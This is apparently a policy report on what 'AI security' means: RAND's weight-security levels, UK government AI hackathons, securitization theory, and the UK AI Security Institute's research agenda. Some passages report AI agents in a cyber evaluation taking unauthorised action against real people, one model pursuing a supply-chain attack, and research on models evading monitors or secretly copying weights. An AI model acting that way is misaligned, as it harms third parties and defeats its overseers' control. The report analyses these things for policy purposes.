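RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts for their study. Irregular, a company whose chief executive helped write the study, reports in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, that the study identifies 38 distinct attack methods and estimates which kinds of attacker could use each. The study then defines five *security levels* by the attackers that a system can probably keep out. The examples in the last column are invented.

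| Level | Attackers that it should stop | Who might come for Ferret |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A student who tries passwords from an old leak |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy opportunities | A criminal who scans thousands of firms for unpatched servers |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | A ransomware gang, or an engineer who copies files |
| SL4 | Leading state-level hackers on standard operations | An intelligence service that wants Ferret among many other things |
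| SL5 | The best of those hackers on top-priority operations | The same service, with Ferret at the top of its list |

The definition of SL5 is cautious, requiring only that a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most such operations. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the first version of a standard for data centres at this level, describes opponents whose expertise is years ahead of what is publicly known. The caution seems justified, because a company cannot properly test its defences against methods it has never heard of.

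Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, summarises a *Financial Times* article of 4 December. In that article, two people familiar with the matter placed OpenAI and Anthropic, the two best-known developers, at or just below SL3, only about halfway up the scale. Anthropic objected that the assessments came from RAND, which had no access to its internal systems. But according to Faisal, Anthropic said in its own August risk report that its current safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or states that combine previously unknown flaws, and that no frontier developer's security was good enough. So Anthropic doesn't claim that it could keep out a determined state, whichever side is right about the exact level.

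The size of the weights helps defenders, because a frontier model takes up terabytes and a company can limit how fast data leaves its network. At 10 megabits a second, a thief would need more than nine days to send out one terabyte, and someone might notice the transfer in that time. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that Anthropic has limits of this kind, though it enforces them in the network, while SL4 requires them to be enforced in hardware.

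Full isolation is harder because researchers have to work inside it. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it doubted isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to find out how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolation soon. Companies are also looking for people who know how spies work. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA.

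RAND's levels cover the theft of weights. A company could reach SL5 and still suffer the later harms in the chain, because these can start without such a theft. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an access key and had used models outside their assigned work, though nobody took any weights. One of the models was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it had been exposed for about two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biological requests.

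A country can also lose its lead without anyone stealing model weights. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses six companies of sending American models millions of requests and using the answers to train their own. The agencies recognise this technique, called *distillation*, as legitimate in itself, but say that these campaigns threaten US technological leadership. Research know-how is also worth stealing, and a person can pass some of it on in a short conversation. RAND found that it needed two scales just for protecting a developer from spies, and its *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes a separate five-level scale for know-how, with 44 ways to attack it.

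### The same flaws for attackers and defenders

The gang and the bank that rent Ferret get the same list of flaws, so attack and defence depend on the same skill. *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 others issued an open letter calling on governments and technology companies to act before attackers did more with AI.

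The British government had already tried using the skill for defence. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month of weekly hackathons in which nine government organisations used frontier models to search the government's public code for flaws. Specialists from AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) worked with them. The organisers gave the teams access to the models, let them build their own tools, and reviewed what was working each week.

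The teams used different designs. One passed each collection of code through six AI agents in turn, and each agent read and challenged the previous one's work. In one case, an agent lowered a flaw's rating after confirming that a backup mechanism was in place. A team member then checked every line by hand. Another team started with conventional scanning tools and had models follow up the results, partly to see whether several small weaknesses could be combined into an attack. A third wrote five sets of instructions, based on an audit of hundreds of services, so that different people could run the same checks on different code.

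Together they reported 407 findings. Some were already known and under control, and others were new. The worst would have let an attacker skip a login, read data or run programs on a government machine. In one case, an outsider could post a comment on a proposed change to the code of an important digital service, and an automatic process would execute commands hidden in it. The outsider might then have stolen the keys the process used and tampered with the code. The departments repaired all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

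The models cost £13,000 to run, or about £32 per finding, not counting the time people spent on checking and repairs. The centre doesn't say how many of the flaws conventional tools would have found alone, so it's hard to judge how much the models added. It does say that the models could trace a weakness from one service to another, which conventional tools can't do.

All of this code was public, so an attacker with a similar model could have run the same search. The attacker would not have needed the best model either. The centre reports that many models at or near the frontier scan code about equally well with a well-designed process. This somewhat weakens the previous link, because stealing the best model gives a thief less of an advantage at this task than one might expect.

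Attackers' and defenders' work differs more after the search for flaws. An attacker needs one flaw that works, while a defender has to check every possible flaw and repair those that matter. The centre found that agents produced possible flaws far faster than people could check them. Repairs have become faster, however. Muncaster reports that the British AI minister said in October that a central monitoring service had already helped cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight.

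The same skill can help to secure AI. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which its staff used frontier models to look for set-up mistakes in their own research platform. Anthropic, according to its roadmap, built an automated attacker and used it against the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons. The attacker tried eight questions on three generations of filters, and in all 24 combinations it matched or beat the best attack that outside testers had submitted for a reward. It took one or two days, compared with weeks or months for the testers.

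Using AI to find security flaws also depends on the AI itself being secure. The British teams could send their code to AI companies with little extra review because it was already public. They plan to move on to non-public code, and the government will then have to trust the model, and the company that runs it, with a list of unrepaired weaknesses in government systems. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre seems to have the same problem in mind, since it gives advice on finding flaws with AI and then on how to do so securely.

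National-security policy can interrupt this work. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* reported that a new US export ban had barred all non-Americans from using Anthropic's most powerful models, and that the effect on the hackathons was unclear. If the centre is right that many models scan code equally well, the teams could probably have continued with other models.

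### What the links justify

A causal link between two problems is a reason for the people working on them to share information, but it doesn't show that one team, one budget or one term should cover both. For example, surgeons who keep seeing people injured in the same make of car have a reason to tell somebody, even though servicing cars isn't their job.

The stolen-weights example supports that kind of arrangement. An AI company knows its own systems, and an intelligence service knows which foreign hackers are looking for weights and how they work, so each needs information from the other. The people who defend power grids and banks need to hear quickly if a theft succeeds. Another RAND report describes four ways to organise this. The government could enforce standards on high-risk developers, or authorise developers to supply federal agencies. An industry consortium could certify companies,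 or companies could regulate themselves with government help, including shared intelligence. In all four, the developer still protects the weights. Nothing in the example requires the intelligence service to run the company's servers, or the company's engineers to have a say in export policy.

The hackathons are evidence in favour of joint projects with a limited task. AISI contributed knowledge of what the models could do, the NCSC knowledge of attacks, and the departments knowledge of their own services. The departments also made the repairs, using their existing procedures. The organisations didn't have to merge, and it isn't obvious that a merger would have found more than the 407 flaws they found. Muncaster reports a similar plan for AISI, the NCSC and a government department to work out together how to contain AI agents that cause incidents.

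The case for a permanent shared system is better where several dangers leave the same traces. Anthropic aims to have comprehensive, central records of its critical AI development by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for theft, sabotage and suspicious behaviour by human and AI insiders. If a large file leaves the network, the investigator doesn't yet know whether a spy, a careless engineer or a model sent it. Three teams with separate records would each see part of the event, and each might assume that it was another team's responsibility. Anthropic's system is still a goal, but the reasoning for shared records doesn't depend on the company.

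A single budget for "AI security" is harder to defend. The hackathons cost little and produced a number that a minister can announce. Raising a developer from SL3 to SL4 takes much longer, and success means that no breach occurs, which is hard to publicize. If one fund paid for both, the cheap and visible work could easily make the fund look successful while model weights were no better protected. Others worry about the reverse, that protecting developers crowds out everything else. Separate budget lines would show either imbalance and still allow joint planning.

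Neither example needs a single term. RAND's levels are useful because they measure one thing. A reader who learns that a company is at SL3 knows roughly who could steal its weights. A general "AI security level" would also have to cover contractors with access keys, customers who distil the model and criminals who rent it. A company with a middling score would not know which of these to work on. RAND deliberately left out misuse through legitimate access, while acknowledging that it matters. Qi and colleagues, who want the subjects managed together, also keep a separate word and test for each.

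## The case that national-security aims displace technical ones

Strict definitions and joint management are both based on the current meanings of "AI security" and don't account for the possibility that one meaning will gradually displace the others.

Suppose that, after years of news about hijacked chatbots, a government announces a large AI security programme, then spends all the money on keeping Ferret, the imaginary model that finds flaws in code, away from foreign armies. Strangers can still get a hospital's chatbot to disclose patients' records. The minister can truthfully say that spending on AI security has never been higher, and the hospital may take some time to realise that none of it was meant for hospitals. If the two kinds of work had different names, the hospital would have realised this at once.

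### Two kinds of computer security

Computing offers a precedent. Nissenbaum, Friedman and Felten (2001), in *Computer Security*, describe trying to work out what a secure web browser should do. They had expected to take their goals from computer security in general, but found two conceptions of it. In the ordinary conception, security protects computer users from things they reasonably fear, such as damaged files, intruders and snooping. The other conception, which comes from national security, deals with threats to the survival of a state or society and can justify measures that people would otherwise reject.

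How people conceive of security can affect which remedy they choose. Nissenbaum and her colleagues compare two ways to make an unsafe neighbourhood safer. The residents can make themselves less vulnerable by fitting metal doors and stronger locks, or they can weaken the threat with round-the-clock surveillance and searches of anyone who looks suspicious. In Ferret's case, the company can control who contributes training data, and the state can threaten to retaliate against any government that steals the model. The threat of retaliation might deter a foreign army, but it won't stop an anonymous stranger from adding doctored examples to the data.

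Nissenbaum and colleagues chose ordinary security for the browser. They expected the two conceptions to share technical mechanisms, but thought that a designer who tried to serve both sets of aims would face conflicting requirements.

Nissenbaum developed the distinction in a 2005 article, "Where Computer Security Meets National Security". According to *The Final Frontier* (Caballero-Anthony, Putra and Punzalan, 2009), she contrasts "technical computer security" with "cyber security". Technical computer security keeps information available, accurate and confidential, mainly by removing weaknesses, and individuals, companies and campaign groups can all advocate for it. Cyber security protects the state against subversion and against attacks on the networks that society depends on. The state advocates for it, using methods that include controlling networks centrally and monitoring their traffic.

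### How an issue becomes a security issue

Nissenbaum drew on *securitization theory*, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In this theory, calling something a security issue is an act, like making a promise. A speaker with enough standing claims that something, called the referent object, faces a threat to its survival. The attempt to securitize the issue succeeds only if an audience, such as a parliament, the public or a group of allies, accepts the claim and so tolerates measures that break the normal rules.

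The book dismissed computer hacking as an example because, although the Pentagon had warned of catastrophic attacks, the three writers thought the warnings had no effect on other security issues. Hansen and Nissenbaum (2009), in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School*, argue that this had since changed, and describe cyber security as "computer security" plus "securitization".

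A broken network does not by itself alarm many people, so those who present it as a national-security threat have to connect it to something that does. Hansen and Nissenbaum show how they link the network to banks, power and transport, and through these to society and the state. The people making these links are often technical experts, whose claims about computers few voters or politicians can check. A problem that seems purely technical also seems politically neutral. Hansen and Nissenbaum call this *technification*. National-security aims can therefore displace technical ones without generals overruling engineers, because the engineers may make the national-security claim themselves.

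Estonia is their main case. In 2007, after the government decided to move a Soviet war memorial out of central Tallinn, attackers flooded Estonian websites with traffic and brought down those of the president, parliament, news media and two largest banks. The defence minister called it a national security situation, and a government adviser spoke of a threat to the country's independence. American newspapers largely accepted the claim, and some wrote of war. Estonia's NATO allies, the audience that mattered most, did not agree that the attacks called for collective defence. Nobody could prove that the Russian government was responsible, and the attackers had not shut down power or traffic systems. But the allies sent experts, and within about a year NATO had a cyber-defence policy and was supporting a new centre in Tallinn.

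### The same steps with AI

Security researchers and companies, as well as officials, invoke national security when they discuss AI. In their talk *The AI Security Landscape*, Lahav, who co-founded the security company Irregular, and Nevo, who works at RAND, urge developers to protect advanced AI from foreign states for the sake of national security. Companies with other interests also invoke it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Amazon's advice to the US government that "technological dynamism and open markets" best serve the country's economic and national security interests. Nissenbaum and colleagues noticed the same habit in 2001, just after a Senate committee approved more money for FBI units that fought hacking and "digital piracy". They thought businesses had succeeded in presenting threats to their own profits as threats to the nation.

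In describing what is under threat, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) also treats a company's files as something a state has reason to defend. It starts with model weights, which embody billions of dollars of research. It adds that many people expect weights to confer geopolitical advantage, and concludes that AI security has become "a matter of strategic competition and national interest".

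It is less clear whether the audience has accepted the claim. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) counts American export controls on chips, restrictions on Chinese investment and limits on visas for Chinese researchers as successful securitization. Leicht, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, doubts that the process has gone far. He points out that when President Trump presented Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in computing for OpenAI, in January 2025, he had an ideal opportunity to speak of strategic victory but talked almost entirely about civilian risks and benefits. The United States later banned foreigners from using Anthropic's most powerful models, which makes Leicht's example less persuasive.

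### How one aim could crowd out another

None of this shows that technical work suffers, because a government could worry about its position in the world and still help hospitals secure their chatbots. The case also requires an explanation of how national-security aims would displace technical ones.

National-security aims may displace technical ones most obviously by drawing away money and attention. The Internet Governance Project's *Cyber security for people or nations* (2009) argued that appeals to national security can inflate budgets and mobilise politicians, while organisations and individuals mostly face ordinary crime and vandalism. Burton (2020) argues that policymakers also approached cybersecurity with Cold War concepts that were poorly suited to a global network of vulnerable computers. If something similar happens with AI, officials may understand a stolen model much more readily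 than a poisoned one, because theft is a familiar part of espionage.

Dunn Cavelty (2014), in *Breaking the Cyber-Security Dilemma*, describes a more direct conflict. Intelligence agencies buy knowledge of software flaws that the makers don't know about, to use against foreign targets. This drives up the price and gives people who find flaws less reason to report them. Agencies have also weakened encryption. Because everyone uses the same software, a flaw that an agency keeps open for itself stays open to criminals too, including those who attack the agency's own country. Here the state's pursuit of security makes computers less secure, even if there is enough money for both national and technical security.

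An agency could face the same temptation with AI. If it found a comment that reliably made Ferret overlook a back door, it could tell the company, or it could keep the comment secret to use against a foreign bank that relies on Ferret. The parallel is imperfect because the company might be unable to fix the weakness, in which case the warning would help it less than it would help a software maker.

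Haste may also lead national-security aims to displace technical ones. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that talk of an arms race with China leads governments to adopt commercial AI models for military work before anyone has shown that they are dependable enough. For comparison, they cite an established scale for safety-critical systems, whose strictest level allows a system to fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. They say that AI developers have no comparable thresholds, and that weak separation between commercial and military models exposes armed forces to flaws in the developers' data and suppliers. On their account, a state that rushes to acquire AI as an asset ends up with AI that is easier to attack.

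Khlaaf and Myers West also give the example of "red-teaming", a technical term whose meaning has changed. In computer security, a red team stages a realistic attack to see whether an organisation notices and responds. In AI, the term has come to mean probing a model for harmful outputs. An official who knows only the older meaning might hear that a model has passed red-teaming and assume somebody has tried to break into the system around it.

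### A practitioner's account

Harriet Farlow believes that "AI security" is changing in a similar way. UNSW BusinessThink's *Harriet Farlow’s AI cybersecurity journey to startup leadership* describes her as the founder and chief executive of Mileva Security Labs, an AI security company. She began working on AI security in 2020 and was later acting technical director of the AI Hub at Australia's signals-intelligence agency.

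Farlow argued in 2026 that interest in AI security had grown suddenly, but that much of it, especially among people concerned with AI safety, was about stopping China from stealing OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. In her view, this shifts the focus of protection from the technology to the companies that build it. She fears that people will neglect weaknesses in the AI systems that organisations already use, including prompt injection, poisoned data and malicious models in public repositories. Better defences around a leading developer's network would solve none of these problems. She still wants developers to have good security and thinks governments have a role in it.

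Her argument is one practitioner's testimony, and she gives no figures for funding or staff. Her company also teaches cybersecurity professionals about the weaknesses she thinks others neglect. But she has seen the field from inside and outside government, and she names a specific change that others could look for.

She complains that national-security reasons have moved attention within the work of securing AI, from systems in use to developers' secrets. That is narrower than national security taking over the work, since protecting weights is itself part of securing AI. Some uses of the phrase fit her account. The *AI Security Workstream* of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is about securing the places where frontier AI is trained and deployed, which leaves out most hospitals. But a June 2026 hearing in the US House of Representatives, which shared its title with Lahav and Nevo's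 talk, was about AI's effects on the country's cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, as Meserole (2026) explained to the subcommittee in *The AI Security Landscape*. That subject falls largely under AI for cyber operations.

Farlow has also seen signs of growth in the field. When she started her company in 2023, she found no grants for AI security and hardly any customers, and many practitioners outside intelligence circles had never heard the term. Three years later, she called AI security one of the most sought-after skills in cybersecurity. The cybersecurity professionals she asked about the term mentioned protecting leading developers from spies, but also its older meaning, securing the AI systems that their own organisations use.

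### Real threats and ordinary politics

One objection is that foreign states do want to steal advanced AI. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues consistently reported that states were targeting American AI. Securitization theory explains how people come to accept a claim but doesn't test whether the claim is true, so showing that officials have securitized AI would not show that they have misjudged the threat. Dunn Cavelty acknowledges this limit in her own analysis of cyber threats and adds that nobody disputes that the incidents are real.

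Protecting developers can also help ordinary users. Someone who steals Ferret's weights can study them at leisure for inputs that fool the model, then use those inputs against every bank that relies on it. Some defences against spies also work against the models themselves. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that a model inside a company might try to copy itself out. A limit on how fast data can leave the network would slow both the model and a thief.

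The other reply is that a security label often doesn't lead to exceptional measures. On the scale in the 1998 book, an issue that gets public money and government decisions is still in ordinary politics. It becomes securitized only when people stop debating it normally and accept that rules can be broken to deal with it. Hansen and Nissenbaum apply a looser test. They cite a presidential commission, a national strategy and the centre in Tallinn as evidence that cyber security had been successfully securitized, but governments set up commissions and centres for many purposes. By the stricter test, an export ban on AI models is a much better example of securitization than the SL5 Task Force. *Security* (2025) describes the task force as a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want to give American developers the option of the strongest protection within three years. Its work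 is technical and has a national-security motive, but it doesn't require anyone to suspend the normal rules.

The measures also vary by country. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares the US, the EU and China, finds that securitization theory explains well how AI got onto the security agenda but is of limited help in explaining what governments then do about it. It argues that their responses depend on their institutions. In China, for instance, the state treats AI threats as challenges to social stability and national development.

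These replies weaken the claim that securitization must lead to displacement, but they don't refute the claim that it can. Routine budget decisions can also displace technical work without anyone declaring an emergency. For example, a ministry might move ten engineers from testing hospital systems to guarding model weights.

The precedent is also mixed. Nissenbaum used "cyber security" for the state's concern, but technical work has since continued under that name. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, for example, helps ordinary organisations protect their systems. The national-security meaning did not displace the technical one, although Dunn Cavelty's example of hoarded flaws shows that it could still do harm.

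### Telling displacement from growth

Suppose 100 people in a country work on AI security, 40 of them on systems in use. Five years later there are 400, of whom 80 work on systems in use. Their share has halved, but their number has doubled, so their specialism has grown, even if they feel outnumbered. If their number had fallen to 25 while the total rose to 400, that would look like displacement. The evidence would be stronger if the missing 15 had moved to protecting model weights than if they had retired.

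Absolute staff numbers can also mislead. If the number of AI systems in use grows tenfold while the number of people securing them only doubles, each system gets less attention. A useful measure would track results as well as staff. Gekker and colleagues cite a 2025 World Economic Forum survey in which only 37% of organisations had a process for checking the security of AI tools before using them. The displacement argument would gain support if that figure stalled while spending on "AI security" rose steeply, and lose some if both rose.

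Gekker and colleagues also provide some of the best available evidence on priorities, though it is mixed. They consulted more than 20 experts and held a workshop at which 14 people scored possible projects. A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI scored highest for importance, even though the paper says that AI's broader role in national-security strategy is not its main subject. None of the top ten projects is specifically about prompt injection, or about the poisoned data and disguised inputs that dominated the field's early years.

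But most of the ten projects are technical or organisational, such as limits on what AI agents may do, which would reduce the damage from a hijacked agent. The deterrence strategy is also missing from a second list, of the ten most cost-effective projects, which ranks a standard set of terms ninth. The paper focuses on frontier AI, so its experts were likely to give developers' problems more weight than hospitals'. Some of its authors also disclose that they work for companies that sell related services. A single ranking can't show a trend, which would require the same experts to score the same projects again some years later.

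*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) uses automated analysis to score policies from 0 to 100 on how closely their language matches descriptions of various aims. Its scores can't reliably separate "Safety & Security" from "National Security". The EU's AI Act gets 61 for the first and 53 for the second, but 20 policies chosen as models of "Safety & Security" averaged 53.3 for that aim and 54.7 for "National Security". The paper presents the overlap as evidence that the two subjects depend on each other, but some overlap was inevitable because both descriptions include cybersecurity. To detect displacement, the instrument would have to distinguish between policies that protect a hospital's model from tampering and policies that keep a model out of a rival's hands, and apply that distinction to documents from different years.

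Even clear evidence of displacement would not show whether the term "AI security" contributed to it, because governments may move money towards national security simply out of fear of their rivals. A fair test would compare programmes that face similar threats, some with a single budget for "AI security" and others with separate budgets for protecting systems in use and for keeping AI from rivals. If work on systems in use shrinks equally in both groups, the shared term is probably not the cause. If it shrinks mainly in programmes with a single budget, the shared term probably made the change harder to notice for people who would have objected.

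## What government AI security institutes do

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a useful case for checking whether the name "AI security" describes the work behind it, because the government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name in February 2025, and plans from before and after the change are public. AISI is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models, often before their release, and reports its findings to ministers and developers. It has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff, according to its *About* page. It has no power to block a model. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the department's policy paper that set it up, states that it is not a regulator and takes no responsibility for release decisions.

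### The government's case for the new name

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary at the time, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later he wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, that the name better reflected AISI's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications" (Kyle, 2025). His examples were the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

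The partners he named fit these examples. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, helps AISI assess scientific abilities that have both peaceful and harmful uses. AISI also works with the NCSC, the Laboratory for AI Security Research and the "national security community". A new criminal misuse team would study AI-enabled crime with the Home Office, the interior ministry. (When the AI Security Institute later explained the team's approach, it was still advertising for someone to lead it.)

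Kyle also said AISI would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. He said his department was addressing these elsewhere, through its work on AI assurance and a scheme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

In all of Kyle's examples, somebody uses AI to harm someone else, as the gang that rents Ferret does, and nobody attacks an AI system. So a reader who takes "AI security" to mean securing AI would misunderstand what AISI is for, at least as Kyle explained it.

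The UK government also maintained that little had changed with AISI's new name. In its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle promised that AISI's work "won't change", and AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that the institute had focused on security from the start. In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to parliament, Kyle (2025) added that the new name better reflected priorities the team had always had.

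The 2023 policy paper partly supports Hogarth. It put "both AI safety and security" in scope and described planned tests of whether models could help with cybercrime or weapons. But it also included tests for biased outputs and systemic discrimination, so leaving out bias was a change. Kyle's alternatives don't fully make up for that omission, because a scheme that supports new ways to reduce bias is useful but doesn't test frontier models for bias.

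### Four readings of the change

Outsiders disagreed about whether AISI's mandate had grown or shrunk. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in a database of national AI policies, describes the new mandate as broader because it adds AI-enabled cyber threats and hostile uses of AI to an original focus on safety. But AISI had been responsible for both since 2023. The entry also dates the renaming to January 2025, a month too early. The only new subject in Kyle's letter is the wider range of crimes, and he removed bias from the mandate.

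Kyle's examples included biological weapons as well as cyberattacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* nevertheless reports that AISI would now be dedicated to countering "AI cyber threats", a narrower remit than Kyle's examples imply.

Meyer (2025) wrote in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic to help transform* that AISI had stopped watching societal risks and no longer seemed to focus on AI "running amok". That was a fair reading of the press release, which doesn't mention loss of control. But Meyer wrote eleven days before Kyle's letter, which ends with a warning from the *International AI Safety Report* that risks may come from the models themselves, not only from people who misuse them. Kyle added that the country must not ignore these risks. On societal risks, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which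 researches AI and society, told Meyer that a range of harms might now go unaddressed.

Khlaaf (2025) saw the defence laboratory's involvement as a sign that the government was turning to the use of frontier AI in defence, and feared that AISI might approve such systems after superficial checks. The official documents instead describe the laboratory as helping AISI assess the dangers of frontier models, which Kyle's letter presents as existing work that would continue. Neither document mentions or rules out testing AI for military use.

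If Infosecurity Magazine was right, most of AISI's later work should be about cyberattacks. If Meyer was right, hardly any of it should be about loss of control or society. If Khlaaf was right, some of it should prepare AI for the armed forces.

### The research agenda

The AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Our Research Agenda* in May 2025, three months after changing its name, and its website still linked to the agenda in 2026. The table sorts the agenda's eleven headings by the meanings of "AI security". The classification is this report's, not AISI's, and someone else might reasonably move a few rows.

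| Heading in the agenda | What AISI studies | Closest meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard Analysis | Whether jailbreaks, poisoned data or hidden instructions get past a model's protections | Securing AI |
| Cyber Misuse | How much models help with cyberattacks, and how to give defenders the advantage | AI for cyber operations |
| Dual-use Science | Scientific abilities that people could misuse, for instance to make weapons | AI as a national-security stake |
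| Criminal Misuse | How much models help with crimes such as embezzlement and impersonation | None, except for cybercrime |
| Autonomous Systems | Whether models could copy themselves, hide their abilities or escape control | None, except for theft of weights |
| Control | How to monitor and restrict models that may work against their developers | None, except for theft of weights |
| Alignment | How to make very capable models honest, so that they don't try to cause harm | None |
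| Human Influence | Persuasion, deception and one-sided emotional bonds with chatbots | None |
| Societal Resilience | Overreliance on AI, unstable markets, changes in employment | None |
| Science of Evaluations | How to measure models' abilities accurately | A method for all of them |
| Capabilities Post-Training | How to bring out the best a model can do in a test | A method for all of them |

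Each of the three meanings has one heading that clearly belongs to it. Two more headings are methods. The other six fit one of the meanings only partly or not at all, and most of these six are what people usually call AI safety.

The areas that fit only partly show how the subjects overlap. One test under Autonomous Systems measures whether a model can secretly copy another model's weights while it does a legitimate job and a second model monitors it. This is a theft of weights in which the thief is an AI. Under Control, AISI plans to find out which traditional security methods, developed against human intruders, also work against AI agents. This plan fits what the Medicare breach suggested about opponents that adapt.

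The table's definition of "national security" is arguably too narrow. AISI chooses its risk domains because they could cause severe and widespread harm and threaten national security, so by its own criteria, persuasion and unstable markets are also national security risks. Under this broader definition, AISI's name is accurate, but people can't infer from it what AISI does, because almost any serious danger would count.

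The agenda's headings don't show how AISI divides its money or staff. AISI says it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and aims because the work is sensitive, and it gives no details of Dual-use Science. The unpublished work is probably closer to national security than the rest, so the table may understate AISI's national security work. Adam Beaumont, the interim director in December 2025, also had a national security background. He had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency.

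The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, which lists 41 posts from January to 26 October 2026, allows a rough check of these claims. Judging by titles and summaries, about a quarter of the posts are about what models can do in cyberattacks or cyber defence. Almost as many are about models that evade oversight or act in unintended ways. Others deal with biology, chatbots that tell users what they want to hear, and how much AI increases workers' productivity. Infosecurity Magazine was therefore wrong to think AISI was dedicated to cybersecurity, though it is the institute's largest single subject. Meyer was wrong about loss of control and half right about society, because research on persuasion and work continues but bias has no heading. There is no public evidence that AISI prepares models for military use.

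All four testing priorities from 2023 remain. "Dual-use capabilities" is now split into three headings, on cyber misuse, science and crime. "System safety and security" is now Safeguard Analysis, and "loss of control" has expanded into Autonomous Systems, Control and Alignment. "Societal impacts" no longer covers bias and discrimination, but it still covers manipulation and now includes markets and jobs. The two documents alone give little indication that "safety" was replaced by "security" in the institute's name between them.

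That suggests the change of name did not displace other work, at least in this case. AISI's Safeguard Analysis includes both poisoned data and prompt injection, which is some evidence against Harriet Farlow's complaint that these are losing attention to the theft of model weights. However, AISI works mainly on frontier developers' models, and Farlow was concerned about the organisations that use AI.

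### How far open models lag behind

In July 2026 AISI published a study of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at cyberattacks. Attackers can remove an open model's safeguards, so the lag is the time defenders have to prepare with the best closed models.

The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks. The short tasks, such as finding a flaw or taking a program apart to see how it works, ranged from those that needed a technical background to those that needed the skills of someone with ten years in cybersecurity. Each model had five attempts at each task. The best known of the simulated attacks takes place on a company network of about 20 machines, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

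AISI then found the closed model with the most similar results and counted the months between the two releases. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. In the simulated attack, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The gap was four to seven months, compared with six to ten for the open models AISI tested in 2025.

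The open models were also cheaper. One run at the company network cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, which didn't get as far. V4-Pro occasionally refused a short task, but the testers got past this by asking again.

The simulated network has no active defenders, so success there doesn't mean that a model could break into a well-guarded company. AISI also treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few networks. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen. GLM-5.2 came out after both and matched neither. ENISA's expectation that open models might catch up with the frontier in 9 to 12 months is therefore still plausible, even though AISI measured a shorter gap.

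AISI has also measured how fast frontier models are improving. It estimates the longest tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, with length measured by how long human experts would take. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes its February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, AISI had put the doubling time at eight months. The newer estimate implies that the length grows nearly sixfold in a year, rather than about 2.8-fold.

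AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 includes a finding about securing AI. According to Computer Weekly, AISI's testers got past the protections of every system they tried, but the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works for many requests, rose from minutes to several hours over a few generations of models. These results don't look like the easy approval that Khlaaf feared.

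### An incident during testing

An accident at AISI fell under more than one of these headings. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October AISI published an investigation of why one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a *supply-chain attack*, in which an attacker tampers with software or services that the victims rely on. AISI also tightened the security of its test environment.

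The incident was a loss of control during a test of AI for cyber operations. Part of the remedy was ordinary security engineering, as it might have been for OpenAI after the Medicare breach. Different teams at AISI study these subjects, and the incident gave them all a reason to talk to each other, which is roughly what Qi and colleagues recommended in 2024.

### The directors' letter of November 2026

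AISI's most prominent statement so far is a letter about loss of control. Its directors sent *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) on 29 November 2026, and the government published it the next day. Burnham read parts of it to a committee of MPs. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript by one of the MPs who questioned him, includes these passages.

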